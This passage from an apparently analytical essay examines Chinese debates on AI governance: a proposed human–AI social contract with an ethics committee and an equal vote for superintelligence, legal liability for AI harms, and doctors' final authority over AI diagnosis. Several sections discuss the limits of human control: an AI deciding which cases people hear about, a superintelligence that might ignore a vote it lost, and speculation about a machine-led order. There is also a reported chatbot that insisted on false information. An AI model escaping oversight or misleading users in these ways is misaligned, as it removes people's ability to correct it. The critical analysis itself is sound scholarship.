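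The opposite error is worse. If a bank's AI has routinely refused loans to people from a poor district, another refusal will not be surprising, and F may stay low while the injustice continues. The team borrow their measure from work on "epiplexity", which the Chinese edition defines, without reference to right and wrong, as the amount of structured information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

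### An example: the locked door

Yang and colleagues mention a conflict between breaking down a door to rescue someone and protecting property. In a fuller version, an AI system could manage a block of flats for old people and be able to unlock any door. Its rules include helping residents whose lives are in danger and never entering a flat without permission. One evening a sensor indicates that Mrs Lin may have fallen.

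Three messages reach the system. The sensor's alert adds 0.1 to the friction score. Mrs Lin does not answer the intercom, which adds 0.2. A neighbour then says she heard a cry, but that Mrs Lin has always insisted nobody come in. This adds 0.3. The total is now 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so the audit begins.

System 2 detects that one rule requires opening the door and the other forbids it, so it marks the conflict "Both". It cannot show that saving a life and respecting a refusal are equivalent. It suspends the decision and sends a summary to the committee.

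While the committee meets, the door stays shut. The system has avoided a choice in the logical sense, but Mrs Lin is still on the floor, just as if the rule against entering had taken priority. Suspension works well for a decision that can wait, such as a loan. In an emergency, whoever decides what happens during the suspension may also be deciding the outcome of the case.

Suppose the committee rules two hours later that the system should unlock a door if a sensor reports a fall and nobody answers for three minutes. The rule is sensible, and people have the final say over it, but the AI then applies it to each case without anyone needing to decide. If another resident drops her sensor and gets into the bath, the system may let strangers in.

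This control is real but limited, like the control legislators have over the officials who carry out their laws. It falls short of the "ultimate decision-making authority" the team promises humanity, mainly because the AI determines when to refer a case to people. Under the Ethical Norms of 2021, people can halt a system at any time. But in the five stages, people set the threshold and then wait for a referral, and they learn about the case from a summary that another AI has written.

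The team aims to detect more than 90% of ethical conflicts and to explain more than 95% of those clearly enough for the committee to rule on them. If a system only just reached both targets, then out of 1,000 conflicts the committee would never hear of 100 and would receive an unclear account of another 45.

Some changes would bring the procedure closer to its promise. For example, Mrs Lin's building could have someone on call with the power to open the door, and residents could choose in advance what should happen in an emergency. Tenants and staff should be able to refer a case themselves, and the committee should see the original messages and be able to withdraw its earlier rulings. These changes are consistent with the team's theory, since the team already wants ordinary citizens to be able to demand explanations and renegotiate the rules.

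### The ethicist AI and its equal vote

The team propose a three-part "ethicist AI" (伦理学家AI) to look after the contract. They chose the name in response to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed kind of system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own.

The first part maps moral opinion, as in the examples of theft and abortion. Where opinion splits into separate clusters, the ethicist AI should leave room for each in the contract.

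The second part settles conflicts between equally legitimate claims by looking for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The team imagine one AI that would treat younger patients first and another that insists all lives are equal. They suggest the equilibrium might be to put young people first in 80% of cases and old people first in 20%, with the young owing some service to the old in return, but they do not derive these figures. An equilibrium depends on what each party wants and can do, so it may favour the stronger side, and it can leave everyone worse off than another arrangement would.

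The third part tests the contract against extreme situations, such as the world running out of resources. If the contract fails, the ethicist AI calls a "constitutional convention" instead of rewriting the terms itself. The team therefore describe the AI's highest power as summoning people to talk rather than judging them.

They also want it to act early. In a story from the ancient political text *Han Feizi*, the physician Bian Que warns a duke about an illness in his skin, then in his muscles, then in his stomach. The duke ignores him until the illness reaches the bone marrow and nobody can cure it. The team match these stages with ethical guidelines, compulsory measures, stricter institutions and finally the law. The general advice is good, but the comparison oddly places the law at the stage when treatment no longer works.

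Superintelligent AI would also take part in the convention. Each time the parties revised the contract, its vote would count as much as that of a person who had refused all AI enhancement. This is hard to reconcile with the team's promise, earlier in the same report, that humans would make the final decision. If people can outvote the AI, they keep control only while they agree among themselves. The team also do not explain who counts as one voter, so a superintelligence that could copy itself a million times might claim a million votes.

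They defend the equal vote on practical grounds. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence would ignore because people could not enforce it. But a superintelligence that could ignore a command could also ignore a vote it had lost. The team, which compares the parties to the citizens of a Greek city, could reply that citizens often respect a law they opposed because they had a say in it. The same may be true of an AI that cares about fairness and keeps its word. However, giving an AI that character is a large part of what alignment is for, so the contract depends on the kind of alignment it was supposed to go beyond.

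### Can AI keep a promise?

Hobbes thought people could not make agreements with animals, because animals neither understand nor accept them. A similar objection applies to current AI. A party to a contract has to understand its obligations, be able to choose whether to keep them, and answer for breaking them. Yang and colleagues agree that AI is not a legal or ethical subject.

They reply that they are not proposing an ordinary exchange of rights and duties. For existing AI, the contract is a way for people to keep examining and changing the relationships they form with machines. This answers the objection, but it makes "contract" largely a metaphor. In Mrs Lin's building, the people who can keep promises are the landlord, the software company and the staff. An agreement among them about when the system may open doors would be valuable and would not require the system to agree to anything.

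The objection would be weaker if future AI became a moral agent, as Zeng thinks possible. People could then make a genuine agreement with it, but they would have much less power to enforce it. The two halves of the Fudan proposal therefore need different kinds of AI, because the committee's final ruling suits a system that people can still switch off and the equal vote is meant for one that they can't.

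### Symbiosis and "always under human control"

Official Chinese documents leave little room for giving AI a vote. The Global AI Governance Initiative lists the people-centred principle (以人为本) first among its proposals, and the Initiative and the Ethical Norms both require that AI always remain under human control. This requirement is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a partner.

Zeng's best reply is that strict control and partnership apply to different kinds of AI. He contributed to the Ethical Norms, and his symbiosis principles give rights only to living AI, which does not yet exist. The slides for his later talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, still include red lines against catastrophic risks alongside symbiosis. So someone could consistently support strict control now and partnership later.

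However, the official texts say "always" and make no exception for future AI. Zeng's position also requires someone to decide when an AI has stopped being a tool, and there is no accepted test. If people decide too late, they may mistreat a being with interests of its own. If they decide too early, a company could resist an inspection or a shutdown order by claiming to protect its product's privacy.

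Yang and colleagues instead present their proposal as a way to implement official policy. They say the AI ethics review measures of 2026, which include "controllable and trustworthy" among their principles, made the work more urgent. They describe their committee as treating people as the purpose (以人为目的) rather than the centre (以人为中心) of the system. On this view, people could share decisions with AI as long as the arrangement served human ends. That fits the people-centred principle reasonably well, but it does not satisfy the requirement of control, because an AI that ran everything for people's benefit would also treat them as its purpose.

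## Ultimate human responsibility and the responsibility gap

In Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms of 2021, the governance expert committee insisted that human beings are the "ultimately responsible entities" (最终责任主体) for AI. In CSET's translation, the same item calls for clear responsibilities for everyone involved, self-discipline at every stage of an AI system's life, and ways of holding people to account. It also says that nobody should avoid an investigation or evade their responsibilities.

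The Chinese word 责任 can mean a duty to prevent harm, blame for harm, or a legal obligation to pay for it. The committee did not separate these meanings, although a person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without being to blame for it.

### From "machines cannot answer" to "a person must"

The committee gave no argument for Article 3(5), but the instrumental view suggests one:

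1. To be responsible for an act, one must be able to understand it and answer for it, for instance by giving reasons, making amends or accepting punishment.
2. AI can do none of this.
3. Responsibility for what AI does therefore belongs to people.

Yuan Wei and Yang Jianlei, the Marxist writers who regard AI as a tool, both accept the second step. However, the argument shows only that any responsibility for a harm belongs to a person, not that somebody is responsible for every harm. When lightning burns down a barn, for example, nobody need be at fault. To trace every harm to a person, we would also have to assume that somebody could have foreseen and prevented it.

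The responsibility gap is a doubt about whether humans can bear ultimate responsibility for what AI systems do. We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control, but a system that learns may do something that its makers never planned and its user could not have stopped in time. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in English in 2004, and Chinese writers have since approached it in several ways.

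### Why large models are hard to foresee

In *通用模型的伦理与治理* ("Ethics and Governance of General Models"), Teng Yan, Wang Guoyu and Wang Yingchun (2022) explain why developers may lack foresight. Writing a few months before the release of ChatGPT, they discuss models trained on huge amounts of data and then adapted to many tasks. Developers do not build the abilities of such a model one by one, and some emerge during training, including ones the developers did not expect.

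Teng and colleagues cite an OpenAI vision model that identified a green apple as an iPod, with a probability of 99.7%, because a label reading "iPod" was stuck to it. People recognise objects by features they understand, while the model relies on statistical links between images and words. Developers who cannot explain these links will struggle to predict where the model will fail.

Many products also depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it. The company that sells a product may be unable to inspect the model inside it, and the model's developer may know little about the product.

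Teng and colleagues, following the American philosopher Don Ihde, say that technology often stands between people and the world, as when we see through glasses or read a machine's condition from its dashboard. They say large models now do something similar, and call this a "human–model (data)–world" relation. Because a model reflects its training data, which may be biased or incomplete, they conclude that people must play a larger part in the loop.

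It is harder to say who is to blame for a bad decision when the user who made it knew only what an AI model had shown them about the situation. Doctors who rely on diagnostic software can be in this position.

The responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears, because developers know that large models make unexpected errors and can prepare for them, even if they may not foresee a particular one. A developer that skips these precautions has chosen to have less control. Teng and colleagues describe how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, starting with the smallest version, to learn about its behaviour and reduce misuse. With early versions of GPT-3, the company reviewed every use and stopped those that might do harm.

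This reply has a limit. If knowing that something might go wrong were enough for blame, developers would be to blame for every accident, however careful they had been. It seems fairer to ask whether they took reasonable precautions against the kinds of harm they could expect, though by that standard nobody will be to blame for some harms.

### Luo and Li: from instrument to quasi-subject

Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026), of Beijing Normal University, think the search for a single responsible person is itself the problem. Their article in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, describes three stages in AI's moral role:

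| Stage | Examples | Role of AI | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Tesla's Autopilot | An instrument that carries moral rules | Designers and users |
| General AI | GPT-4, the protein program AlphaFold, the companion robot Paro | A collaborator | People and AI together |
| Superintelligence | Hangzhou's traffic system, as an early hint | A quasi-subject | Unclear, because human ethics may no longer apply |

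The first stage is the most convincing. Designers give a product what the French sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour call a "script", which encourages some actions and discourages others. For example, driving software can make it easier to keep a safe distance but harder for the driver to intervene instantly. Luo and Li say that Autopilot contains rules that prioritize protecting the people in the car over pedestrians, though they cite no evidence for this.

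In Luo and Li's account of an accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company points out that its system only assists the driver, who must watch the road at all times. But the name "Autopilot" suggests something more capable, and people become less alert when they use such a system for a long time. Luo and Li argue that calling the system a tool hides how much it contributed to the accident. Responsibility becomes so diffuse (责任弥散) that it is hard to find anyone who clearly has it.

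The later stages are weaker. Paro is a robot that comforts people and is far from general intelligence. The Hangzhou system adjusts traffic lights to changing conditions, but the city chose the goal and can replace the system. Luo and Li admit that today's examples are fundamentally different from real moral subjects. Even so, they suggest that in a conflict with people, superintelligence might bring about a new order led by machine moral subjects. This prediction about power gives no reason to think that the machines would be responsible for their actions.

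They themselves conclude, more modestly, that an ethics of responsibility for AI should rest on how AI mediates between people and the world rather than on any resemblance to a person. This approach spreads responsibility across a network of designers, users, technology and social conditions, and includes preventing harm as well as assigning blame afterwards.

Luo and Li call this approach "beyond anthropocentrism", but people would do nearly all the work. Designers should assess how a product will affect its users' behaviour and include those users in the design process. Users should stay critical and report problems. Governments should write clearer laws and arrange regular audits. The technology should be transparent and controllable, which also depends on people. None of this conflicts with Article 3(5).

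### Can a machine take a share of the blame?

Luo and Li conflict with Article 3(5) when they say that people and AI share responsibility at the second stage. Anyone who accepts Yang Jianlei's view that AI has neither consciousness nor moral responsibility must also reject this sharing. If an AI system bears a fifth of the responsibility for an injury, the people involved bear only the other four fifths. The system owns nothing, so it cannot compensate the victim, and it cannot regret what happened, so the sharing helps only the people whose responsibility is reduced.

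Luo and Li could reply that ignoring the machine's part also lets some people escape responsibility. They describe the traditional view as holding that technology is neutral and its users bear all the responsibility. On that view, the driver, not the designer, is blamed for a design that made careful driving less likely.

This is a good objection to blaming only users, but it does not refute the Marxist version of the instrumental view, in which a technology's owners matter at least as much as its operators. Yuan could accept everything Luo and Li say about misleading names and fading attention and use it as evidence against the company.

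A Marxist could also object that contributing to a harm is different from being responsible for it. A wet road can contribute to a crash without being responsible for it. Unlike the wet road, the software was designed by people who could have designed it differently, but that is a reason to hold those people responsible. The idea of mediation is therefore most useful for deciding how to divide responsibility among people. It can show that a driver deserves less blame, and a manufacturer more, than we would think if we considered only who was driving.

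Under Chinese law, as in Yang's view, the machine itself cannot be responsible. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot insisted that the address was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost the case.

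According to an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the court held that AI is not a civil subject under current law, so the promise was not legally binding, and that it did not count as the company's promise either. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) adds that the company had met its duty of care, because it had used common methods of improving accuracy and warned users about errors. The outcome fits the logic of the responsibility gap, since nobody had to pay because the AI could not be responsible and the company had been careful enough.

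### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that it is a judicial policy document that creates no new law. It guides courts in applying existing laws, such as the Civil Code, and so has considerable practical authority.

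Article 3, in the court's own text, makes fault the default. Unless another law provides otherwise, someone who suffers harm from AI must show that a person or company was at fault. Judges should consider:

- the setting in which people used the AI system
- how autonomous (自主化程度) and how transparent it was
- its potential risks and how widely they could spread
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
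- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

The last two factors deal with the responsibility gap fairly well. The court mentions foresight and control for users, but looks at precautions for developers and providers. A developer could therefore be at fault for an error it did not foresee if it had left out an available safeguard.

The court does not state what effect autonomy should have, and Article 3 contains no rule that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Autonomy could count against a developer, for releasing a system that needed stronger safeguards, and in favour of a user, who had less chance to intervene. A remark by Li Jian, a senior judge at the court, supports this reading, although Li was talking about copyright. Li said that liability should match a party's ability to control the risk and its duty of care, as Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports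 in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary for the Beijing News.

For generative AI, the court adds in Article 7 that a provider is liable for a chatbot's false and damaging statement about someone if that person complains and the provider does not act promptly. Users who deliberately provoke such statements are liable themselves. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that providers cannot predict everything users will type or check every answer in advance.

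However, providers cannot always wait for a complaint before acting. Writing in the court's newspaper, Jiang Peishan (2026) describes the drafting in *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* ("Technology Is Not an Exemption Card"). Members of the court's judicial committee said that companies should not take the profits without the responsibility. Where a violation is obvious, judges may apply an existing Civil Code rule that makes a provider liable if it knew or should have known about the violation and did nothing. Jiang also mentions a case in which a provider was liable because its AI had invented a criminal offence, so the Hangzhou ruling does not protect companies from every claim about false output.

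Sun Haoliang (2026), a jurist at Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* ("Translating the Rules") that self-driving cars and other physical AI products come under a stricter rule, product liability. Under the Civil Code, even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm that a defect causes. To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how far the user controls it. Product liability would presumably also cover robots, although self-driving cars are the usual example.

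Sun draws the distinction because, he argues, generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly cause physical injury. This is broadly true, but the line is somewhat unclear. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine can do more harm than a faulty robot vacuum cleaner, and the American man who killed himself after becoming attached to Gemini had been talking only to software. Where the line falls would depend largely on how strictly courts interpret "directly".

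Claimants may also find it difficult to prove fault. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, on false personal information, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) identifies causation as a particular problem. He would presume fault when a company violates someone's rights while processing personal data, so the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. He would keep the ordinary rule for other cases. In *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"*, Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, welcomes the opinion because companies can no longer use the neutrality of technology as a defence. But he thinks the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply.

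### One accident, two kinds of answer

Suppose Mr Wu buys a car that can steer and brake by itself but requires him to keep watching the road. The manufacturer has advertised it as "self-driving". After months without trouble, he starts reading messages while driving. One rainy evening the software fails to recognise a broken-down van, and the car hits it. The van's driver, Ms He, has 600,000 yuan in uninsured losses.

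On the traditional view that Luo and Li criticise, Mr Wu is responsible because he was using the tool. Yuan would also ask whether the company had used a misleading name to sell more cars. Luo and Li would also consider the design that let Mr Wu's attention fade, and the regulators who approved the car or failed to object to the advertisements. Teng and colleagues' account suggests also asking whether the display gave him any sign that the software could not detect its surroundings properly in the rain.

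These answers are useful for preventing future accidents, but Ms He cannot use them to determine whom to sue. If we followed Luo and Li's second stage literally and assigned the software 20% of the responsibility, there would be nobody to pay 120,000 yuan of her losses.

*最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026), a report by CCTV's finance channel, sets out the Supreme People's Court's rule for cars with driver assistance. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver combine to cause the same harm, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller in a single lawsuit.

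In an interview for 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains that each side pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are impossible to tell apart. If the judge found Mr Wu 70% responsible and the manufacturer 30%, Mr Wu would pay Ms He 420,000 yuan and the manufacturer would pay her 180,000. If the judge could not separate their shares, each would pay 300,000.

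The interview calls this arrangement 人机共担, "shared between human and machine". The company that made or sold the machine bears the machine's share, so the arrangement differs from Luo and Li's second stage, although the phrase sounds like it.

To work out the shares, the judge can order the manufacturer to hand over the car's driving records. If the manufacturer refuses without a good reason, the judge may accept Ms He's claim that the records would have counted against it. Mr Wu may also have his own claim, because the opinion lets consumers sue over misleading descriptions of what a car can do.

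Mr Wu may still face prosecution. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases on criminal liability for dangerous driving. According to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), drivers keep full responsibility for driving safely after they switch on driver assistance. This applies even if they have left the driver's seat, as Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports. The rule is compatible with splitting the compensation, because Mr Wu's duty to watch the road does not shrink when the manufacturer has also made a mistake. But the rule is demanding if Luo and Li are right that long use makes people less alert.

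Suppose instead that Mr Wu had been watching the road with his hands on the wheel, and the car swerved into the van too suddenly for him to react. A software flaw caused the swerve, and no test available when the car went on sale could have found it. Mr Wu would not be at fault. The manufacturer may also avoid liability, because the Product Quality Law excuses a producer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Ms He might then get little or nothing beyond what insurance pays.

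This is how the responsibility gap appears in law, and declaring human beings ultimately responsible does not close it. Legislators can close it by deciding in advance who will pay. The Road Traffic Safety Law partly does this for cyclists and pedestrians by making the car's side pay at least some of their losses even when the driver did nothing wrong. If the car had hit a cyclist instead of the van, the cyclist would have received some compensation, even though Mr Wu would have been no more to blame.

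## The doctor's final decision: human control in medicine

In hospital rules dating from 2017, Chinese regulators give the final diagnosis to a qualified doctor. The Ethical Norms of 2021, by contrast, put AI under the control of "human beings" without specifying which ones. Few Chinese writers on medical ethics dispute that a doctor should make the final decision. They disagree more about what a doctor must do to make a decision rather than merely sign it, and about who is liable when the decision is wrong.

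### From restricted technology to national target

An official list of restricted medical technologies, *限制临床应用的医疗技术（2015版）* (2015), put AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment in the same group as proton therapy and stem cell transplants for blood diseases. Regulators considered these techniques safe and effective but difficult and risky, so only hospitals with suitable staff and facilities could use them.

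*人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范（2017年版）* (2017) ("Management Norms for AI-Assisted Diagnosis") then set detailed rules for diagnostic software and decision-support systems that have passed clinical trials and strongly affect a patient's care, for instance by influencing the choice of treatment or adding a lot to the bill. The rules do not cover AI built into medical equipment.

Under these norms, an AI system's output is only a reference. It cannot serve as the final diagnosis (最终诊断), which a qualified clinical doctor must make. At least two doctors, each with five or more years of clinical work in the relevant specialty, must decide and issue the opinion. Doctors new to the technology need six months of training, including 20 hours of theory and 20 AI-assisted diagnoses. The norms exempt senior doctors who had already handled 300 AI-assisted cases in the previous five years, though few can have met this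 condition in 2017.

Hospitals also have to follow up patients and assess their results. A companion document, *人工智能辅助诊断技术临床应用质量控制指标（2017年版）* (2017), provides the formulas. Accuracy is the share of AI-assisted diagnoses that agree with pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue. The "gain rate" compares AI-assisted diagnosis with diagnosis by people alone, for the same staff and time:

gain rate = (accuracy with AI − accuracy without AI) ÷ the higher of the two

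If doctors were right 90% of the time alone and 95% with AI, the gain rate would be 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%. A negative rate would mean the software was making diagnoses worse.

The National Health Commission revised the list of restricted technologies in 2022. A notice from the Inner Mongolia Health Commission (2022) names the 12 technologies on the new list, which include AI-assisted treatment but not AI-assisted diagnosis. Because the 2017 norms were written for restricted technologies, they may no longer bind hospitals that use AI only for diagnosis.

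By then, regulators were more worried about online care. China had over 1,700 internet hospitals at the end of 2021, according to a newspaper report, *如何更好保证线上诊疗质量？* (2022). On some platforms, customers chose a medicine first and then received a matching prescription, sometimes from AI software.

The commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine responded in February 2022 with trial rules, *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）*. Doctors must verify their identity before seeing patients online, and no other person or AI software may impersonate or stand in for them (Article 13). The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and Article 21 forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically (自动生成处方). If a patient's condition has changed, or the doctor judges that this is really a first visit, the doctor must end the online consultation and send the patient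 to a physical hospital (Article 18).

Article 24 supports this control indirectly by forbidding any link between medical staff's income and drug sales. A doctor who earned money from each sale would have a reason to approve any drug the software suggested.

The word "automatically" leaves some doubt about whether AI may draft a prescription for a doctor to approve. A doctor who reads an AI draft, changes the dose and signs it has arguably written the prescription. This is harder to say of a doctor who clicks "approve" every twenty seconds, although the two prescriptions would look the same in the records. Regulators could tell them apart by checking how long each consultation took, since platforms must keep a complete record and give provincial authorities access to their data. The rules also encourage provinces to use AI to check whether the treatment doctors give online is reasonable.

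Some businesses have ignored the ban. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Chi Zhang, 2026) describes a Shanghai pharmacy chain that used AI on an internet hospital platform to produce 350 fake prescriptions for human albumin, a blood product, in four days. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) reports that officials in Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, while hospitals and clinics were rushing to adopt generative AI.

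The opinions of November 2025 mainly promote wider use of AI. The National Health Commission issued them with the state planning agency, the industry ministry and the authorities for traditional medicine and disease control (CCTV News, *Five Authorities Issue Opinions on Promoting and Regulating the Application*, 2025). By 2030, nearly all primary-level institutions, including village clinics, should have AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment. Larger hospitals should widely use AI to interpret medical images (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector*, 2025). The stated aim is to improve quality and efficiency while keeping care safe and accessible (Lin, *Guidelines to Boost 'AI+' in Healthcare and Medical Services*, 2025).

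The official goal of "assistance" is compatible with leaving the final decision to a doctor. But the 2017 norms were written for hospitals with at least two experienced specialists, and a village clinic may have one general doctor. Such clinics could benefit most from AI, but they have the fewest people who can check it. Regional authorities can help somewhat. For example, the Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）* promotes both routine use of AI diagnosis in primary care and county-level centres that review prescriptions for local clinics.

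### A thousand scans and one signature

The health commission also wants AI to save doctors' time. Its 2024 guide to AI uses, *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, recommends software that reads images quickly and drafts reports. It lists lighter workloads and lower staff costs among the benefits. These benefits are hard to achieve if a doctor carefully checks every result.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI program to screen 1,000 people for a disease that 20 of them have. The program has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 19 of the 20 sick people. Its specificity is 90%, so it clears 882 of the 980 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 98.

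| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| AI does not flag it | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hospital tells its doctor to read only the 117 flagged scans. Of these flags, 84% are false alarms, and the doctor can spare those people further tests. But the doctor cannot catch the one case the program missed, because that scan is among the 883 that nobody reads.

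If the doctor signs all 1,000 reports, a qualified person has formally made every final diagnosis, but in 883 cases the doctor has only passed on the program's result. A second signature, as in the 2017 norms, would not help if the second doctor also looked only at flagged scans.

One solution is for doctors to read every scan. At three minutes each, all thousand scans would take 50 hours, compared with just under six for only the flagged ones, so the hospital would lose nearly all the time it hoped to save. This might still be worthwhile for a deadly disease that doctors can treat if they find it early.

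A quicker option is for the doctor to read a random tenth of the unflagged scans, which adds about four and a half hours. The sample has only a one in ten chance of including the missed patient, but it helps the hospital learn how often the program fails. If the hospital screened 10,000 people a year and the program missed ten, the samples would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

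The 2017 quality formulas could easily leave out a missed diagnosis. Patients whose scans look suspicious may have tissue taken, which gives the hospital a pathology result to compare with the diagnosis. A patient whose disease is missed goes home and has no pathology result until the disease becomes apparent in some other way.

Even if the hospital knew whether each person was sick, overall accuracy would be misleading. The program correctly classifies 901 of 1,000 people, or 90.1%. A program that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 980, or 98%, but would be useless. Hospitals need to know separately how many sick people a program misses and how many healthy people it flags.

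A final signature gives the doctor control only over the results the doctor examines. The Fudan team's ethics committee has the same weakness, because it hears only about the conflicts that software refers to it. In the hospital, the more important decisions are how readily the program flags a scan and which scans a person reads. The manufacturer and the hospital's managers usually make those decisions long before the doctor signs.

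### Must a doctor always decide?

In *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新*, an article in 中国医学伦理学 (Chinese Medical Ethics), Chen Bingshu and Wang Yue (2024) propose gradually permitting "independent" use of AI products that have a specific purpose and relatively low risk. For high-risk products that current regulation does not yet cover, they suggest "institutional pre-certification".

The proposal would at least make it clear when no doctor is involved. Patients would know that software had produced the result, and its manufacturer could no longer rely on a doctor to catch errors. Regulators would need to test the software much more thoroughly before allowing its use.

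It is hard to decide what counts as low risk, because the same program can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Software that sorts photographs of skin blemishes does little harm if every patient sees a doctor anyway, but if a "normal" result sends patients home, a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

Zhang Xin, the Party secretary of Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, takes the more usual position in *China Science Daily*'s report on the 2026 medical ethics meeting in Hefei. Zhang says that AI must not overstep its role and become the decision-maker, and that doctors should keep both the decision about treatment and the responsibility for it. According to Zhang, national policy and an expert consensus on hospital AI take this position too, under the formula 人机协同，以人为主 ("people and machines work together, with people in the lead").

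Zhang Xin's main reason is that a medical decision combines information about the patient, research evidence and clinical guidelines with the patient's own values. This argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis, because an 85-year-old's wish to stay at home affects whether to operate but not whether a scan shows a tumour. The argument also gives the patient a larger role, so Zhang favours shared decisions, in which doctor and patient choose together with support from AI.

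One could therefore support both positions by letting software rule out a disease in some routine tests while people continue to make all treatment decisions. The two tasks would still be hard to separate in screening, where a negative result usually means that the patient gets no treatment.

### The doctor as a mouthpiece

A doctor can keep the legal power to decide but no longer be a subject, meaning someone who makes judgements and can answer for them. Chi Zhang, of Tianjin University's law school, warns that doctors may become a mere "mouthpiece" of AI. Patients have traditionally trusted doctors partly because doctors could explain their advice. If a doctor passes on a recommendation whose basis nobody can inspect, the patient may have to decide whether to trust the machine rather than the doctor.

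Chi Zhang cites an earlier article by Zhao, Sun and Yue (2025) in 中国医学伦理学 for the related concern that AI weakens the doctor's leading role in informing patients and so makes their consent rather hollow.

But doctors have always relied on things they cannot fully explain. Few could describe how every blood test works, and doctors prescribed some useful drugs long before anyone understood them. A doctor needs to know how often a method is wrong, and for which patients. In the screening example, the doctor could tell someone with a flagged scan that about five out of six such people turn out to be healthy. The doctor can give this helpful explanation without knowing how the program works, but the hospital needs to collect figures on its own patients, because a program may perform worse there than in the manufacturer's tests.

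The loss of doctors' skills is a more serious worry. According to Chi Zhang, the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large models that handle text and images lists "skill degradation" among the risks of using them in diagnosis. Another is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Together they would undermine the doctor's final decision, because the doctor would be less willing and less able to challenge the machine.

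The screening example suggests how this could happen. A doctor who reads only flagged scans sees 117 cases instead of 1,000, and hardly any that the program classifies as normal. Experienced doctors may get out of practice. Trainees may never learn what a healthy scan looks like, which they need to know to recognise a false alarm.

The 2017 norms offer some protection by requiring five years of clinical experience, but this works only if doctors gain that experience without much help from AI. If nearly every clinic has AI assistance by 2030, a young doctor could easily complete the five years without ever having worked alone. Hospitals could prevent this by having trainees record their own reading before they see the program's result.

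So far, the concern in this debate that doctors will lose skills rests on warnings rather than measurements. To test it, researchers could ask doctors to read similar sets of scans without AI, once before they start using a program and again a year later. If the doctors missed more disease the second time, that would be much better evidence of lost skill than their own reports.

### Who is liable for a wrong diagnosis

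Chi Zhang divides medical AI into four types and proposes different duties for each. In general, Zhang would hold doctors more responsible the more control they have over a decision, and less responsible the harder it is to see how the AI works.

| Type of AI | Example | Who decides | What the patient hears | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that turns speech into medical notes | Doctor | At most a routine mention | Doctor |
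| Adviser | Stroke imaging platform at Beijing Tiantan Hospital | Doctor, after reviewing the advice | That AI took part, and why the doctor followed or rejected it | Doctor for the decision, developer for defects a careful doctor could not detect |
| Collaborator | Intensive care system at Tianjin Haihe Hospital | Doctor and AI together, with the patient making the final choice | How they reached the plan and what is uncertain | Mostly the patient, if the doctor explained properly |
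| Autonomous | Surgical robot that acts alone within set limits | AI, with the patient's prior permission | That AI will act alone, and its risks | Mainly the developer if the AI exceeds the permission, otherwise mainly the patient |

The first two types fit the existing rules well, but the third does not, because the doctor, according to Chi Zhang, no longer has final authority, and responsibility passes to the patient along with the decision.

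The Haihe example does not support this, because the doctor still has the final say. When the system there predicts danger, it suggests a treatment, but the infusion pump gives the drug only after a doctor confirms the plan. It also makes little sense to give responsibility to patients in intensive care, since many are unconscious and others are too ill to compare treatment plans.

The fourth type has a similar problem. People who agree to an operation accept that it may go wrong even if the surgeon does everything properly, but they don't usually agree to be mainly responsible for the result. Chi Zhang would keep developers liable in proportion to their fault, but patients would struggle to prove fault in a system that nobody can explain. The responsibility gap would therefore remain, and patients would bear the loss.

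Chi Zhang includes two safeguards against autonomous AI. Patients could always refuse it, and doctors would have to be able to stop it and take over at any time. These closely resemble the rights to refuse and to halt in the Ethical Norms, but Chi Zhang makes clear who holds each one.

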